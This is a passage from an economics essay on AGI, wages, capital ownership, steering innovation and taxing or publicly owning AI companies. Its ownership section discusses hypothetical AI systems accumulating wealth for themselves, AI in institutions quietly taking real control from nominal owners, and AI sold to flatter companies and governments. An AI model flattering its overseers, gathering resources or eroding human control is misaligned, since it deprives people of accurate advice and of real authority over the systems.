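The limit can also rise if other industries bid up the price of computing. At $1 a unit, the original bookkeeper could earn up to $4. Restrepo does not expect wages to fall to zero, because computing used to keep the books cannot also search for new medicines, and hiring a bookkeeper frees it to do so. People would earn the most by doing the work that requires the most computing to automate. If the bookkeeper can also comfort frightened patients, and an hour of that would take 60 units of computing at 50 cents each, she could earn up to $30 for the hour.

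People cannot escape the limit by specialising. Restrepo calls work a bottleneck if the economy cannot keep growing unless the supply of that work grows or its price rises without limit. Examples include producing energy and delivering goods. If only people drove delivery vans, a fixed number of drivers would have to deliver a growing output of machine-made goods, so automating the driving would become profitable too. He calls other work supplementary, such as crafts, hospitality and perhaps academic economics, because growth can continue without more of it. People might keep some of this work permanently, but only at pay too low to make automating it worthwhile.

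Wages can therefore hold steady while labour's share of income shrinks towards zero. Write H for the computing it would take to replace everyone's work, and Q for the computing that the machines supply. Then:

labour share ≤ H / (Q + H)

Workers receive at most half of all income if Q equals H, and at most a thousandth if Q is 999 times H. Restrepo cites estimates of 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁸ operations a second for each person's work and up to 10⁵⁴ for all the computers that might eventually exist. His figure for existing computers is 10²¹, less than a thousandth of the capacity of eight billion brains. The formula describes a distant limit and is little help in predicting the next few years.

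Restrepo also argues that workers as a group would earn more than they did before automation. If a representative group of them moved to a zone without AGI and produced everything in the old way, they would earn what people earned before, so a competitive economy has to pay at least that much to keep them. He acknowledges that the argument fails if the zone has to compete with machines for other scarce resources. He expects AGI to expand the supply of land and energy, and adds that people own these resources anyway. But a tenant does not own the land she lives on, and higher rents would make her poorer even if landlords gained more than she lost.

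Commenting on Restrepo's paper, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) call the benefit to workers "much less assured". Restrepo compares full automation with no automation, and workers could still lose in moving from today's partly automated economy. *Discussion* cites research by David Autor and Thompson showing that wages fall when machines take over mainly the most expert parts of a job. It also warns that the owners of AI could gain enough political power for workers to receive less than the value of what they produce.

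The transition could be slow. Thompson and colleagues note that Restrepo assumes computing will grow without explaining who would pay for it. They cite a 2024 analysis of computer vision tasks by Svanberg and colleagues, which found that people would remain cheaper than machines for decades even if the cost of automation halved every year. Audiences also want human athletes, so no amount of computing can fully replace them.

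*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) raises a further doubt by giving physical work its own automation costs. The title refers to the roboticist Hans Moravec's observation that machines often do badly at movements people find easy. In this version of the model, physical bottlenecks can keep labour's share above zero even if computing grows without limit. Restrepo assumes that computers can control whatever hardware a job requires, so the disagreement is largely about robotics. Plumbers, for example, would keep their bargaining power for as long as robots were bad at plumbing or expensive to use.

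### Who would own the machines

Trammell and Patel accept, for the sake of argument, the assumptions of ownership's defenders that property stays secure and that AI serves its owners. They then ask who those owners would be.

Until now, returns on capital have tended to fall as capital accumulates. A carpenter gets little from a third hammer, and as hammers become plentiful, carpenters' labor becomes more valuable and wages rise. The economist Thomas Piketty argued in 2013 that inequality nevertheless tends to grow without limit, because the rich save more and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past but will probably be right about an automated future. Once robots can swing the hammers, more capital no longer raises wages, and nearly all income goes to the owners of capital.

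Capital is already very unequally distributed. The Gini coefficient measures inequality from 0, where everyone has the same, to 1, where one person has everything. Trammell and Patel put it at 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and well over 0.9 for shares in public companies. About a quarter of Americans have no net wealth, and 42 per cent held no shares in 2022. Poorer families with assets often own a house, which does not help build or run robots. Ordinary savers may also be unable to own the most profitable assets, since they mostly cannot buy into private firms, whose share of American corporate capital has risen from 8 per cent in 2000 to 19 per cent.

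Small differences in saving would then have large effects. Suppose two families start with equal fortunes and both earn 20 per cent a year. One reinvests everything and the other spends half its returns. After fifty years, the family that spends has about 117 times its original fortune, but the other is about 78 times as rich as that and owns almost 99 per cent of their combined wealth. The spending family lives in luxury but has almost no influence left over what the economy builds.

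Poor countries have caught up with rich ones by importing machines and know-how, which quickly make their workers more productive. If machines can run without workers, Trammell and Patel expect this catch-up growth to stop, leaving each country's income roughly proportional to the capital it started with. They conclude that only a global and highly progressive tax on capital could keep inequality from becoming extreme.

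In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, the economist Brian Albrecht (2026) accepts that capital's share of income could rise a great deal but disputes that it will approach 100 per cent. For that to happen, either machines must be perfect substitutes for people, so that no one has a comparative advantage in anything, or capital must grow forever. Capital keeps growing only if new machines always earn enough to cover their loss of value and pay savers a return for waiting, which he puts at 3 to 5 per cent a year. Rapid progress makes this harder because it makes last year's machines obsolete. If a chip loses 40 per cent of its value in a year and savers want 5 per cent, it has to earn 45 per cent of its price that year to be worth buying.

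Albrecht is right that an economy could settle somewhere in between, and the difference matters to people without property. If labour's share of income fell from 60 to 30 per cent while the economy tripled in size, workers as a group would earn 50 per cent more than before. He adds that as long as production still needs workers, taxing capital would hurt them, because they would have less equipment to work with. His objection also applies to Restrepo's result, which assumes that computing grows without limit. But if labour's share halved, people's incomes would still depend much more on what they owned.

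### Owning a share without having a say

Shares would protect a small shareholder's standard of living far better than her say over what the company does. Someone who owned a ten-millionth of a company that made $1 trillion a year in profit could receive up to $100,000 in dividends, but she would have only a ten-millionth of the votes.

Even a large owner might struggle to follow what her assets were doing. Most investors today know little about what happens inside their companies, and they rely on directors, auditors and courts to notice if managers cheat them. If AI systems ran the companies, in industries that changed every few months, an owner could see that a dividend had arrived but not whether it was the right amount. Davidson replies that the owner's own AI would watch the companies for her, much as venture capitalists invest other people's money today, and that this could fail only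 if AI were quite seriously misaligned.

In the discussion of Davidson's notes, Kulveit argued that owners would struggle to keep a stake in the whole economy during a radical technological transition. An index fund holds established companies, while much of the growth may come from new ones. Another reply pointed out that most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI, however good their AI advisers were. This is a serious problem for small savers, but a law that keeps out the public would probably keep out AI systems too. The restriction therefore mainly explains how wealth could move from poorer people to richer ones.

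If AI systems could accumulate wealth of their own, people's share of the economy would fall even if only a small part of each gain went to machines. Suppose that people start out owning everything and that each time their capital doubles, a tenth of the gain goes to organisations that machines control. After ten doublings, people would be about 613 times richer but would own only 60 per cent of the economy.

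Kulveit also doubts that formal ownership or office will continue to bring real control. His example is Britain's tax authority, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, which descends from bodies that collected customs for the king in about the thirteenth century. Medieval kings had considerable say over the taxes and could spend the revenue, but the present king has little more than his name on the letterhead. Kulveit expects AI systems inside governments and companies to serve the institution's interests, while the people nominally in charge approve what the systems propose.

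One commenter on Davidson's notes objected that British kings did not lose their power through gradual, peaceful change. Charles I was executed, James II was deposed, and later kings gave way partly because they had seen what happened to others. The objection weakens the example as a case of peaceful disempowerment, but it also shows that a legal title to rule could not protect its holder once other people had the means to take power. Davidson asks why officials would not notice what was happening and change their AI systems' goals. Kulveit and colleagues say that competition would put those who did so at a disadvantage, but they have not fully answered the question.

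Davidson himself imagines a scenario in which officials fail to notice. AI companies find that truthful systems criticise their makers and annoy their customers, so they sell flattering ones and come to believe the flattery. Governments also prefer advisers that justify what they already want to do. He calls the scenario "more convincing than I expected" but still thinks it unlikely, partly because AI will have to be truthful wherever people can check its answers.

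He also expects rich owners to keep control of culture, because writers and film-makers, human or not, would have to please them. Kulveit replied that people with hardly any money can shape what the rich want, and gave the example of anonymous accounts run by people in India and Pakistan, which he believes influence Elon Musk's views. If an owner's tastes and opinions came from machines, she might get everything she asked for but have little control.

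### What keeps property safe

Owners need a state that enforces their rights. Kulveit argues that the state would become more important to people's security once they lived off property or taxes. Davidson questions this because property already depends entirely on the state. But a worker who loses her savings can earn more, while a person whose labour has no value may have no way to recover. Automation would therefore make confiscation far more dangerous to the victim, even if it did not make confiscation more likely.

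The blogger Zvi, in *Dos Capital*, complains that people who debate the economics of AI often leave key assumptions unstated or don't realise they are making them. Secure property may be one of these assumptions. According to Slashdot's *Stratechery Pushes Back on AI Capital Dystopia Predictions*, the technology analyst Ben Thompson finds it contradictory to imagine AI dominating everything while property law stays stable. He also expects people to invent new kinds of valuable work, as they did when machines replaced farm labour. AI dominance and stable property law could coexist, since AI systems that obeyed their owners could enforce the law very effectively. But the people who controlled those systems could enforce some claims and ignore others, and someone with a few shares would have little leverage over them.

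Trammell and Patel accept that robot armies could make revolts easier to suppress, but they think democracy could survive even if people's work were no longer useful, because power also comes from the ability to cause destruction, which AI may spread more widely. They hope people could have enough of this power to demand a say in how laws are written, but not enough to devastate the world. They compare maintaining people's power to exercise, which people once got from physical work and now have to get on purpose by going to the gym. But unlike exercise, the power to cause destruction threatens the government, which gives it a strong reason to disarm people.

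## The view that technology should be steered so that people stay needed

People who live off shares depend on somebody else to protect their property. Supporters of steering would rather people kept an older protection, which is that others need their work. They argue that engineers can choose to build a machine that lets a nurse treat more patients rather than one that replaces her. Engineers mostly build what companies will buy and investors will fund, so governments could change what they build by changing what is profitable.

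### Two directions for innovation

Labour-replacing technology does a worker's job, while labour-augmenting technology makes the worker more productive at it. *The Turing Trap* (Brynjolfsson, 2022) argues that this difference affects workers' bargaining power. An employer whose machines are useless without skilled workers has to share the proceeds with those workers. If the machines can work alone, people's income depends on decisions by whoever controls the machines. The trap is that people who lose their economic power also lose the political power they would need to recover it.

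The name "Turing Trap" refers to Alan Turing's 1950 test, which a machine passes if nobody can tell its answers from a person's. Brynjolfsson thinks that many researchers have tried to imitate people ever since, although machines that do what people cannot would be worth more. In his thought experiment, the mythical inventor Daedalus automates every job in ancient Greece. The Greeks get endless leisure and free clay pots, but they still have no modern medicine. Most of the value created since ancient Greece has come from new goods, which also brought new kinds of work. Jet engines let each pilot carry passengers much further in an hour, and air travel grew so much that airlines hired more pilots.

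The thought experiment shows that automating old jobs is a poor substitute for inventing new goods, but people will not necessarily make those goods, because a sufficiently capable machine could.

### Which tools make skills more valuable

In *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) call a technology pro-worker if it makes human skills and expertise more valuable by expanding what workers can do, which is a stricter test than whether it raises productivity. Expertise earns high pay only if somebody needs it and few people have it. American air traffic controllers and school crossing guards both prevent collisions, but controllers earn about $145,000 a year and crossing guards about $40,000, because almost any able-bodied adult can learn to be a crossing guard in three days.

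The paper describes several hypothetical AI tools for aircraft mechanics. One guides an untrained person through each repair, so that "any kid with a screwdriver" can do it. Repairs become cheaper, but airlines stop paying for training they no longer need. Another helps a qualified mechanic diagnose rare faults and does her paperwork. She can take on harder jobs, though beginners with the same tool may compete with her for them. A simulator that teaches mechanics to maintain spacecraft would avoid this competition, because hardly anyone does that work yet.

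Acemoglu and colleagues sort technologies into five kinds:

| Kind of technology | Example | Value of workers' expertise | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour-augmenting | Electric cable stripper in place of a hand tool | Could rise or fall | Little change |
| Capital-augmenting | Lighter, faster cable stripper | Could rise or fall | Little change |
| Automating | Robot that installs cable | Falls | Falls |
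| Expertise-levelling | Device that lets a technician measure blood oxygen without a laboratory | Rises for newcomers, may fall for others | Could rise or fall |
| Task-creating | Fibre optics, which electricians had to learn to install | Rises | Rises |

They consider only technology that creates new tasks unambiguously good for workers. Even a better hand tool can lower pay. If it lets electricians wire twice as many offices in a day but the price of wiring falls by 60 per cent, they earn a fifth less.

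New tasks also explain why two centuries of automation did not drive labour's share of income to zero. British weavers' earnings fell by two-thirds in the early nineteenth century, but railways, offices and new industries later created skilled jobs. In 2018, more than 60% of American workers had jobs in specialities that did not exist in 1940. But the new jobs often went to different people from those who had lost the old ones. After 1980, automation mostly displaced factory and clerical workers, while much of the new work required more education than they had.

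Some tools already come close to the definition. A Chinese delivery platform added a voice chatbot for couriers with hearing impairments, who had struggled to phone customers, and their customer reviews caught up with those of other couriers. Engineers at Schneider Electric reportedly write maintenance reports in half the time with an AI assistant. But there are no data on how the assistant has affected their wages, so there is better evidence that such tools work than that they raise pay.

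The economist Joshua Gans, in *WTF is pro-worker AI*, doubts that anyone knows what the term means. An example from Acemoglu and colleagues supports his doubt. They compare an assistant that helps cleaners plan their work with Amazon's app for hiring, monitoring and dismissing delivery drivers. They guess that the two use much the same technology and differ in what the employer intends, and they cannot say which use will be more profitable. If a government subsidised the assistant, employers might therefore later use it for surveillance.

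AEI's *The Mirage of “Pro-Worker AI” via Public Policy* (2026) objects that a technology's effect on jobs depends on millions of business decisions that officials cannot plan. Brynjolfsson agrees that officials probably cannot tell in advance which inventions will augment people. He prefers broad incentives, such as taxes, that leave the choice of tools to firms. This answers part of the objection, since a government can make hiring cheaper without picking the right software.

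### Why firms might replace people too often

Managers may want technology to weaken a union or stop the firm sharing profits with workers, as well as to increase production. They therefore may not buy every tool that would make their staff more productive. Suppose that workers earn more than they could elsewhere because only they know how to make a popular product. Replacing them with machines could raise profits even if the machines produced less, because shareholders would no longer have to share the proceeds. Acemoglu and colleagues cite evidence that firms target such well-paid tasks for automation.

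Firms also ignore harm to others. A town where many people lose their jobs may see more addiction, crime and early death, but the employer pays for none of this. Firms have too little incentive to train workers, because a firm that teaches a worker to use new tools may lose her to a competitor. Brynjolfsson reports that each dollar spent on machine learning may require nine more on skills and other intangible investments, so the shortfall in training could be large.

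Developers have their own reasons to favour replacement. The leading AI companies already know how to build and sell automation software, and start-ups design products that those companies might buy. Each year of investment makes it more expensive to change direction, a pattern known as path dependence. Acemoglu and colleagues also blame an ideology that treats AGI as the field's highest goal. Not every company shares it. Axios' *Mira Murati locks in massive Nvidia compute deal* (2026) reports that Murati's company, Thinking Machines, has reaffirmed its focus on tools that work directly with people, though its customers could still use those tools to employ fewer people.

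Governments could influence developers by buying different products. Public insurance pays for 43 per cent of American health care, and taxpayers fund 92 per cent of spending on schools. When Congress offered hospitals money for adopting electronic records in 2009 and penalised those that did not, the share using them rose from about 10 per cent to nearly 100 per cent in less than a decade. The case shows how much influence a large buyer has, although it is harder to check whether a tool has made nurses' skills more valuable than whether a hospital has installed it.

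Acemoglu and colleagues list nine policies, including stricter competition law, more say for workers, and legal protection for people whose expertise companies use to train AI. They would also relax licensing rules so that nurse practitioners with AI tools could do more of what doctors do. This proposal fits awkwardly with their definition because it would make doctors' expertise less scarce, though it would benefit nurses and probably patients.

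### The tax advantage of machines

Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo, in *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?*, argue that American firms automate more than is good for society because taxes fall much more heavily on labour than on capital. They compare effective tax rates, which account for deductions as well as the rates set in law. Sara Brown's summary of their research for MIT Sloan gives an average rate of 25 per cent for labour over several decades and 5 per cent for capital (equipment, software and buildings combined) in the 2000s and 2010s. Tax Foundation's *Increasing the Tax Burden on Automation Hurts Workers* reports that the researchers put the capital rate at 15 per cent in the 1990s. Brookings' *Does the U.S. Tax Code Favor Automation* gives a higher rate for labour, above 28.5 per cent.

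Suppose that a warehouse worker costs 100 before tax and a machine that does the same work costs 110. For simplicity, treat the tax rates as surcharges on those costs:

Worker: 100 × 1.25 = 125

Machine: 110 × 1.05 = 115.50

The firm saves 9.50 by choosing the machine, even though the machine uses more resources. The treasury collects 5.50 instead of the 25 it would have collected on the worker, so it loses 19.50. Together, the firm and the treasury are 10 worse off, which is the machine's extra cost before tax, and the worker has to find another job. At these rates, a machine could cost up to 19 per cent more than a worker before tax and still be cheaper after it. If both rates were 15 per cent, the worker would cost 115 and the machine 126.50, so the firm would keep the worker.

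The researchers' proposed fixes focus on bonus depreciation, a rule that lets firms deduct much of an investment's cost immediately rather than over its useful life. Congress has since made the rule more generous. The immediately deductible share had fallen from 100 per cent in 2022 to 40 per cent at the start of 2025, but a July 2025 tax law permanently restored the full deduction for most equipment acquired after 19 January 2025.

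A full deduction can cancel the corporate tax on an ordinary investment. At the federal rate of 21 per cent, a firm that spends 100 on a machine saves 21 in tax, so the machine costs it 79. If the machine brings in 110 a year later and is then worthless, the firm keeps 86.90 after tax. Its return on the 79 is 10 per cent, the same as it would be without the tax. Firms can deduct wages immediately too, but workers' pay is also subject to payroll and income taxes. The estimate of 5 per cent does not apply to the present law, but the 2025 change makes it unlikely that the gap has closed. In February 2026, Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson still wrote that firms that hire people bear a much heavier burden.

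ITIF (2020), a technology policy think tank, rejects the estimates of how heavily labour is taxed relative to machinery, and says that higher taxes on machinery would significantly reduce wage growth. Tax Foundation points out that supermarket staff can do other useful work when self-checkout machines take over the tills. A tax on all equipment would also make tools that help workers more expensive, such as the aircraft mechanic's diagnostic tool. Lower taxes on labour would narrow the gap in tax rates without raising the price of equipment, but the government would have to find the revenue elsewhere.

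The gains from tax reform look useful but limited. Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo calculate that moving from the tax system of the 2010s to the best possible one would raise employment by 4.02 per cent and labour's share of income by 0.78 percentage points. Labour's share of American national income fell from 58 to 52 per cent between 1981 and 2016, so the reform would reverse about an eighth of that fall.

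### When steering is better than redistribution

A government could instead let firms build whatever technology produces the most and then compensate the people who lose. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) shows how this could work in a model where AI raises the wages of workers whose skills complement it and lowers the wages of those it can replace. A tax on the first group can fund a subsidy to the second and leave both better off than before AI. The model assumes that people work just as much whatever the tax, so redistribution does not reduce output.

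In practice, taxes and benefits waste some resources because they cost money to run and change how people behave. In *Steering Technological Progress* (2026), Korinek and Stiglitz find that steering is worth more when social safety nets are less efficient. In their model, they judge an innovation by how well it complements labour, how the affected workers' incomes compare with other people's, and how large a part labour plays in producing the goods concerned. In a 2021 draft, they gave intelligent assistants that make workers more productive as an example of a labour-friendly innovation.

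A simplified calculation, separate from their model, illustrates the choice. One AI system would add 100 to national income, all of it for the owners. Another would add only 90, but 30 of that would go to workers as wages and 60 to the owners. A government that wants workers to receive 30 can promote the second system, or it can allow the first and tax the owners. If delivering a dollar to workers costs the owners $1.20, they pay 36 and keep 64, so redistribution is better. If it costs $1.50, they pay 45 and keep only 55, so steering is better. Write D for the income that steering gives up, W for the wages it brings workers, and c for the waste on each dollar that redistribution delivers. Steering is better when:

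D < c × W

In this example, D is 10 and W is 30, so steering is better if redistribution wastes more than 33 cents for every dollar it delivers.

Korinek and Stiglitz find that as technology makes labour less valuable, the benefits of steering rise at first but decline past a threshold, after which the best policy relies more on redistribution. One reason for the decline may be that steering costs more as machines that work alone improve. In the earlier calculation, if forgoing those machines costs 40 instead of 10, steering is better only if redistribution wastes more than $1.33 for every dollar delivered. Korinek and Stiglitz expect steering to focus increasingly on making people's lives better and less on making their work more productive.

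### Giving people their own AI

Drago and Laine's programme is more ambitious than that of Acemoglu and colleagues because it aims to keep people economically relevant even after AGI arrives. They sum it up as "avert, diffuse, democratize". Averting AI catastrophes would remove one reason governments could give for putting AI under central control. Diffusing AI means building tools that help people with their work now, and later giving everyone AI systems that serve them personally. Democratising institutions means tying them more closely to ordinary people before the incentive to neglect those people becomes strong.

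The programme draws on an idea promoted by Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, that people can decide which technologies to build even though they cannot decide which are possible. *The Intelligence Curse* applies this to incentives, on the theory that technologies influence which kinds of society can compete. Its authors would welcome better ways for people to coordinate but doubt these will arrive before AI starts replacing workers.

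The Cognitive Revolution's *Confronting the Intelligence Curse* summarises Drago's advice. Societies should invest in open-source AI, so that the owners of a few models cannot collect excessive profits. Companies should let users control their economically valuable data, and individuals should guard their know-how.

Drago's company, Workshop Labs, is trying to turn this advice into a product. On its product page, it offers to train a private AI model on a person's data. The model learns the person's style and knowledge, and new emails, documents and calendar events keep it up to date. The company promises "AI that makes you irreplaceable", but gives no evidence on the page that users earn more or are harder to replace.

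Workers could lose bargaining power once an employer owns software that holds what they know, so Workshop Labs wants workers to own it themselves. A sales manager who kept a model trained on her knowledge when she changed jobs would have something to bargain with. But if her new employer could demand a copy as a condition of hiring her, she would have trained her own replacement. The model would also lose its value if a general AI system could sell just as well without access to what she knows.

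### If machines become better at every task

Steering looks much less attractive if machines eventually do everything better than people, even people with good tools. Suppose an automated clinic can treat a patient for $20, while a clinic with a doctor charges $100, of which $80 is her pay, and gets slightly worse results. For the same $100, a government could buy the automated treatment and give the doctor $80. Her income would be unchanged and her patients would be slightly healthier.

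A subsidy would not make the doctor needed either. If she went on strike, the automated clinic could take her patients, so she would have no more leverage than someone who received the same money as a benefit. A law requiring a doctor to approve every treatment would give her some leverage, but only until the legislature repealed it.

Acemoglu and colleagues think that this situation is far off and that it would be foolish to plan as if AGI were certain. They argue that AI is better suited to collaborating with people than to working alone, because it can give useful advice despite its mistakes but would have to be almost flawless to work unaided. That was a reasonable argument for many skilled jobs when they made it in early 2026, but it weakens as AI becomes more reliable. They also acknowledge that some combinations of people and AI perform worse than one of them alone. Employers will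 have little reason to keep people in jobs where this happens.

Another reply is that steering would slow the loss of jobs, giving governments more time to set up new taxes, benefits and forms of ownership, which can take years. INET, an economics research institute, summarises Korinek and Stiglitz's approach as steering technology in the short term while building new systems for the long term. The delay would achieve little if governments did not use it to build those systems.

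The argument from bargaining power seems more persuasive. Brynjolfsson compares automation with free trade, which economists recommended on the understanding that the winners would compensate the losers. He writes that the winners broke this bargain as they gained power. A promise to support people after automation has the same weakness, because payment is due when the recipients are least able to demand it. If workers have only an even chance of receiving a promised transfer of 30, it is worth 15 to them on average. Steering could therefore be worth some lost output if workers used the time it gave them to secure rights that would be hard to take away later.

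Finally, people may keep some work, such as sport or teaching, because customers want a person to do it. Restrepo's limit on wages would not apply to such work, but customers would still need money to pay for it. If only a few families owned the machines, they might hire human tutors, cooks and musicians at whatever wage they chose, because everyone whose other work had lost its value would be competing for these jobs.

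## The view that the public should own or tax the machines

Advocates of public ownership or taxation would give everyone a legal claim on what the machines earn instead of subsidising jobs that machines do better, which is an expensive way to hand out money. The public could own shares in the companies that own the machines, or the government could tax those companies, their owners or their customers. Each kind of claim creates different incentives for governments, companies and voters.

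### Half the stock of the AI companies

In June 2026 U.S. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*. A sovereign wealth fund is a publicly owned investment fund, often built from oil or mineral income. Sanders's fund would hold half the stock of American AI companies. He argues that the public should share in the wealth because AI gets its value from books, code, art and conversations that generations of people produced.

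The bill covers any company that takes in more than $200 million a year from AI data centres, computing equipment for AI, advanced robotics or large AI models. A model counts as large if training it took at least 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Companies under common control count as one, so a firm can't escape by splitting itself up. A company would owe nothing until its AI sales passed $200 million, when it would owe half its stock, so a firm near the limit would have a strong reason to stop growing. Companies with other businesses would have 90 days to separate them from their AI business.

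Companies would pay in newly issued shares. A company with 100 shares would issue another 100 and give them to the fund. It would keep all its cash and equipment, but a founder who owned 20 per cent of it would then own 10 per cent.

The bill also taxes later share issues, although Sanders calls this a one-time tax. Whenever a company sold a share to an investor or gave one to an employee, it would have to issue a matching share to the fund. Suppose a company is worth $200 billion and the fund already owns half. It raises $20 billion from new investors and is then worth $220 billion, of which private shareholders still own half, or $110 billion. The new investors want $20 billion worth of shares for their money, which leaves the old private shareholders with $90 billion instead of $100 billion. The company would have to turn the $20 billion into $40 billion of value before they broke even.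 Companies would therefore have a reason to borrow or reinvest profits rather than sell shares, and to pay their engineers in cash.

A seven-member Independent Commission for Democratic AI would manage the fund. The president would nominate its members from lists drawn up by the leaders of the two chambers of Congress, and the Senate would confirm them for five-year terms. No more than four could belong to the same party, and the president could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance.

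The commission would vote the fund's shares. Because the fund would receive half of every class of share, founders who control their companies through shares with extra votes would lose half of those votes. With exactly half the votes, the commission could block anything that needs a majority but would need some support from other shareholders to pass anything. It would also put as many directors on each board as its shares allowed. Those directors would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency, and shareholders could not sue them for doing so at the expense of profit.

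### A thousand dollars a head

In *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, the senator's office estimates what the fund would be worth at current share values, and says that an annual payout of 5 per cent could give everyone in America more than $1,000. The multiplication is right, for a population of about 340 million:

$7 trillion × 5% = $350 billion

$350 billion ÷ 340 million people ≈ $1,030 each

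The payment itself is much less certain. The bill authorises Congress to spend 5 per cent of the fund's average value each year, less running costs, but Congress would still have to pass a law to spend it. The money is also meant to help pay for health care, education and housing, which would leave less for payments to individuals.

The fund might not have the cash, either. Under the bill, it can't be required to sell shares to make a payout. If it never sold any, the money would have to come from the dividends that companies pay to shareholders. The fund would receive half of these, so the companies would have to pay out $700 billion a year to give it $350 billion. Fast-growing companies tend to reinvest their profits instead. If dividends came to 0.5 per cent of the shares' value, the fund would collect $35 billion, or about $103 a person. The commission could choose to sell shares, but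 the fund would lose the votes attached to them. If it sold 5 per cent of its holding every year, its stake in the companies would fall from half to about a quarter after 14 years.

Sanders's office says that if the companies lose value, they would bear the losses, not the federal government. Taxpayers would have put in no money, but the fund would bear half of any loss. If share prices halved, the payment would fall to about $515. Such payments can vary a lot. By the bill's own figures, the dividend from Alaska's oil fund fell from $3,284 in 2022 to $1,000 in 2025.

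Even the full $1,030 would be a small supplement to a wage. To pay everyone $30,000 a year at the same payout rate, the fund would need about $204 trillion, 29 times its estimated size. Sanders's office expects the fund to support a decent standard of living only "eventually", if the companies keep growing fast.

### Where the bill and Trump's plans stand

The Senate sent the bill to its Finance Committee on the day Sanders introduced it. BillTrack50's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026), a tracking page whose latest entry dates from early July, lists a single sponsor and no further action. Democrats will control Congress from January 2027, but bills lapse when a Congress ends, so Sanders would have to introduce his again. According to NDTV Profit's *AI Giants Could Face A Regulatory Reckoning As US Democrats Take Congress*, the party's main plans for AI concern electricity costs,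 independent safety assessments and companies' legal liability, and do not include a public fund.

President Donald Trump has shown interest in public ownership since at least February 2025, when he ordered officials to plan a sovereign wealth fund. None existed when Beecher Local published *Sanders bill would give U.S. stake in AI companies* (2026) in June. On 5 June he said officials would consider public stakes in AI companies, and suggested that the arrangement could be "a partnership with the American public". Stan (2026) noted in *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* that no legal mechanism for this existed. Vice President JD Vance said Trump prefers "pre-distribution" to giving away cash, according to Tom's Hardware's *Bernie Sanders files bill proposing 50% public ownership of US AI firms*. Pre-distribution usually means arranging who owns assets before they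 earn anything, rather than taxing the owners afterwards.

The US government has acquired stakes in companies one at a time. CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses* takes its count from the Cato Institute, a think tank that favours free markets. The best-known stake is in the chipmaker Intel, of which the government took almost 10 per cent for $8.9 billion in August 2025. By April 2026 the stake was worth $36 billion, according to The Business Times' *Trump administration weighs taking Nvidia stake*. That is about $106 for every American, but the federal government owns the stake and no individual has a claim to it.

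Trump has since talked about going further. Asked in November about a similar deal with Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, he said "maybe I should do it". At the start of December 2026, he had not yet raised the idea with the company. He told TIME "I might" when asked about OpenAI and Anthropic, according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*. His officials are divided. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent argued that Nvidia does not need government aid, according to Townhall's *Trump Pushes Federal Stake in Nvidia As Cabinet Official Warns Against It* (2026). The Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, opposes any government ownership of AI firms, as BOL News reported in *Pentagon’s Emil Michael urges Trump administration to reject government stakes*.

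### What the AI companies propose

Some AI companies have themselves asked for a public fund. OpenAI's *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) proposed one that would give every citizen, including those who own no shares, a stake in AI-driven growth. According to Mint's *‘Maybe I should do it’*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed in July giving the government 5 per cent of the company and suggested that other leading AI companies contribute as much. If every company in Sanders's estimate did so, the fund would hold about $700 billion, and paying out 5 per cent of it would give each person $103. The companies would give up some wealth but almost no control, because a 5 per cent shareholder can rarely block a decision.

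Anthropic, another leading developer, has suggested "national sovereign wealth funds with stakes in AI", according to Sanders's summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*. Such a fund would also "shape the sector's behavior", in the words quoted in the bill, which implies some say over what companies do. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested a tax in 2025, telling Axios that the government might take about 3 per cent of the revenue each time a customer uses a model. He later published policy proposals in an essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*.

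### What each tax would change

A government can also tax the income from machines without owning anything. Which tax it chooses would change what companies build and where.

| Tax on | What it discourages | How to avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Wages | Hiring people | Replace them with machines |
| Consumption | Spending, as against reinvesting | Reinvest, or spend abroad |
| Capital | Saving and building machines | Move profits or assets abroad |
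| Computing | Any heavy use of computers | Write more efficient programs, or move the data centre |
| Tokens | Buying AI services | Run a model in-house |

The economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood argue in *Public Finance in the Age of AI* that the best tax would change as machines took over more of the economy. When people have lost much of their wage income but still account for most consumption, a consumption tax could become a government's main source of revenue. Later, autonomous AI systems might use a growing share of resources. A tax on what people buy would then miss much of the economy, and governments would have to tax the AI systems.

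Korinek and Lockwood treat this later tax as a harvesting problem, like deciding how many fish to take from a lake. Taking more now leaves less to grow. If machine capital grew by 20 per cent a year, it would reach 38 times its original size after twenty years, but only about 14 times if a government took 5 per cent of it at the end of each year. The right rate therefore depends on how much people care about the future compared with the present.

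A consumption tax would give the government a small reason to want people to have money. But if the government takes a fifth of everything people spend, it gets back at most $20 of every $100 it hands out, so it still loses money. Trammell and Patel worry most about owners who reinvest nearly everything, and the tax would collect little from them.

A tax on computing would make people slightly more competitive with machines. In the earlier example of Restrepo's limit on wages, a bookkeeper could earn no more for an hour's work than the $2 of computing that would replace it. A 20 per cent tax would raise that limit to $2.40. But it would also make it more expensive to search for new medicines, or to run a tool that helps a mechanic diagnose faults.

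AI models read and write text in tokens, each often a word or part of one, and companies commonly charge by the token. A flat tax on each token would fall equally on a cheap translation and an expensive legal analysis, so developers would try to use fewer tokens for the same work. Taxing revenue, as Amodei suggested, would avoid this. On sales of $1 trillion, his proposed rate of 3 per cent would raise $30 billion, or about $88 for each American. But a bank that ran its own model would buy no tokens and pay no tax, which would give other large companies a reason to do the same.

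### A government that lives off AI companies

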